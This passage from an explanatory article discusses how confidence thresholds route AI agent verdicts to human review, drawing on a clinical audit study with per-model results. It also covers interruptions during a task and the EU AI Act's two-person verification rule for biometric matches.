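In the main example, c is 0.90, a is 8,800/9,000 and h is 919/1,000, so R is 97.2%, which matches the 281 errors. The value of h depends on the cases as well as the reviewers, and it may fall as the score gets better at choosing hard cases.

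Chatrath and colleagues applied the method, called READY, to 16 agents and 750 clinical audits. In one audit, the agent had to search a patient's record and decide whether acute kidney injury developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts with confidence below a threshold went to human review. They chose each agent's threshold on half the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. To qualify, a system had to be right in at least 76% of cases, with 95% statistical confidence.

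The study assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the low-confidence verdicts right, but no clinician actually reviewed them. It also calculated how low the reviewers' accuracy could fall before a system no longer qualified. The table gives the results for six agents.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | AUROC of stated confidence | Sent to review | Lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system qualifies |
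|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 0.645 | 41.6% | 89.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | none |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Gemini-3.1-Pro's confidence took only five different values across all its audits. None of these values was a usable threshold, so all of its cases had to go to review.

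GLM-5.2 failed for the opposite reason. Its threshold sent so few cases to review that even perfect reviewers could not have raised the system's proven reliability to the 76% target. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower confidence bound was 72.5%. Chatrath and colleagues had already aimed five percentage points above each target when they chose the thresholds. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the systems qualified with this margin and only 46% without it. An operator who picks the threshold that just meets the target on past cases will therefore often miss it on new ones.

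The last column is the most useful for an operator, who can compare it with the reviewers' measured accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna would no longer qualify if reviewers were right 88% of the time instead of the assumed 90%, while Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify with much less accurate reviewers. Reviewers' accuracy should be measured on the low-confidence audits, which may be the hardest for clinicians too.

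The target was also easy, since the best agents nearly met it without any review. In the system built on Claude Sonnet 5, about 16% of the verdicts that nobody would review were wrong. To meet a higher target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. No system could exceed 90%, because reviewers were assumed to be right only 90% of the time. In these audits, stated confidence was good enough for comparing agents, but too weak to achieve high reliability without extensive human review.

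### Asking for help during a task

In the READY experiment, review starts after the agent has finished. A person could also intervene while the agent is working, by approving a risky step, answering a question or taking over. Chatrath and colleagues explain that this is harder to test because the intervention changes everything the agent does afterwards. Researchers can apply many thresholds to one set of finished audits, but they have to run or simulate the agent again for each rule about when to interrupt. READY allows for such tests, but the clinical study did not include one.

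The models that Yang and colleagues trained make a similar choice before they start, but they hand questions to a stronger model rather than a person. The training labels record only whether the model itself could solve each question, so it learns to hand off questions it would fail, even if the stronger model would fail them too. To train an agent to ask a person, developers would need to know which requests the person can answer and how disruptive each interruption would be.

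Unnecessary questions add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and has a 5% chance of asking an unnecessary question at each step. It will ask one unnecessary question per task on average, and about 64% of tasks will include at least one. A person who has answered many such questions may start approving requests without reading them, and then review no longer protects against the serious ones.

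### Review that the law requires whatever the score

Some rules require human review even when a score is high. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits an organisation from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Remote biometric identification means identifying people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. One example is a camera search against a watchlist. The rule does not cover software that only confirms people are who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares travellers with their own passports. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, so many of the most likely users may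 be exempt.

Under the original Act, this requirement was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such high-risk systems until as late as December 2027, so an operator has to check the amended timetable before relying on either date.

The two-person check addresses false matches between people who look alike, which image-quality scores can't predict. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 4%. If the second checker follows the first, the figure stays at 20%, so the law's requirement of separate verification matters. The same resemblance may fool both checkers even when they work separately, so the real figure is probably between 4% and 20%.

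Requiring two people to confirm each match means some true matches are rejected, even when both people are careful. If each wrongly rejects 3% of true matches, about 6% fail to get both confirmations. The workload can be small, though. A watchlist search of 10,000 passers-by that produces 10 alerts needs only 20 checks, far fewer than the 1,000 reviews in the main example.

But the rule applies only when the system reports a match. If a poor photograph makes the system miss someone on the watchlist, the two checkers never see the case. An agency can therefore keep the compulsory check on every reported match and also use a quality score to help choose which of the many non-matches people should review.
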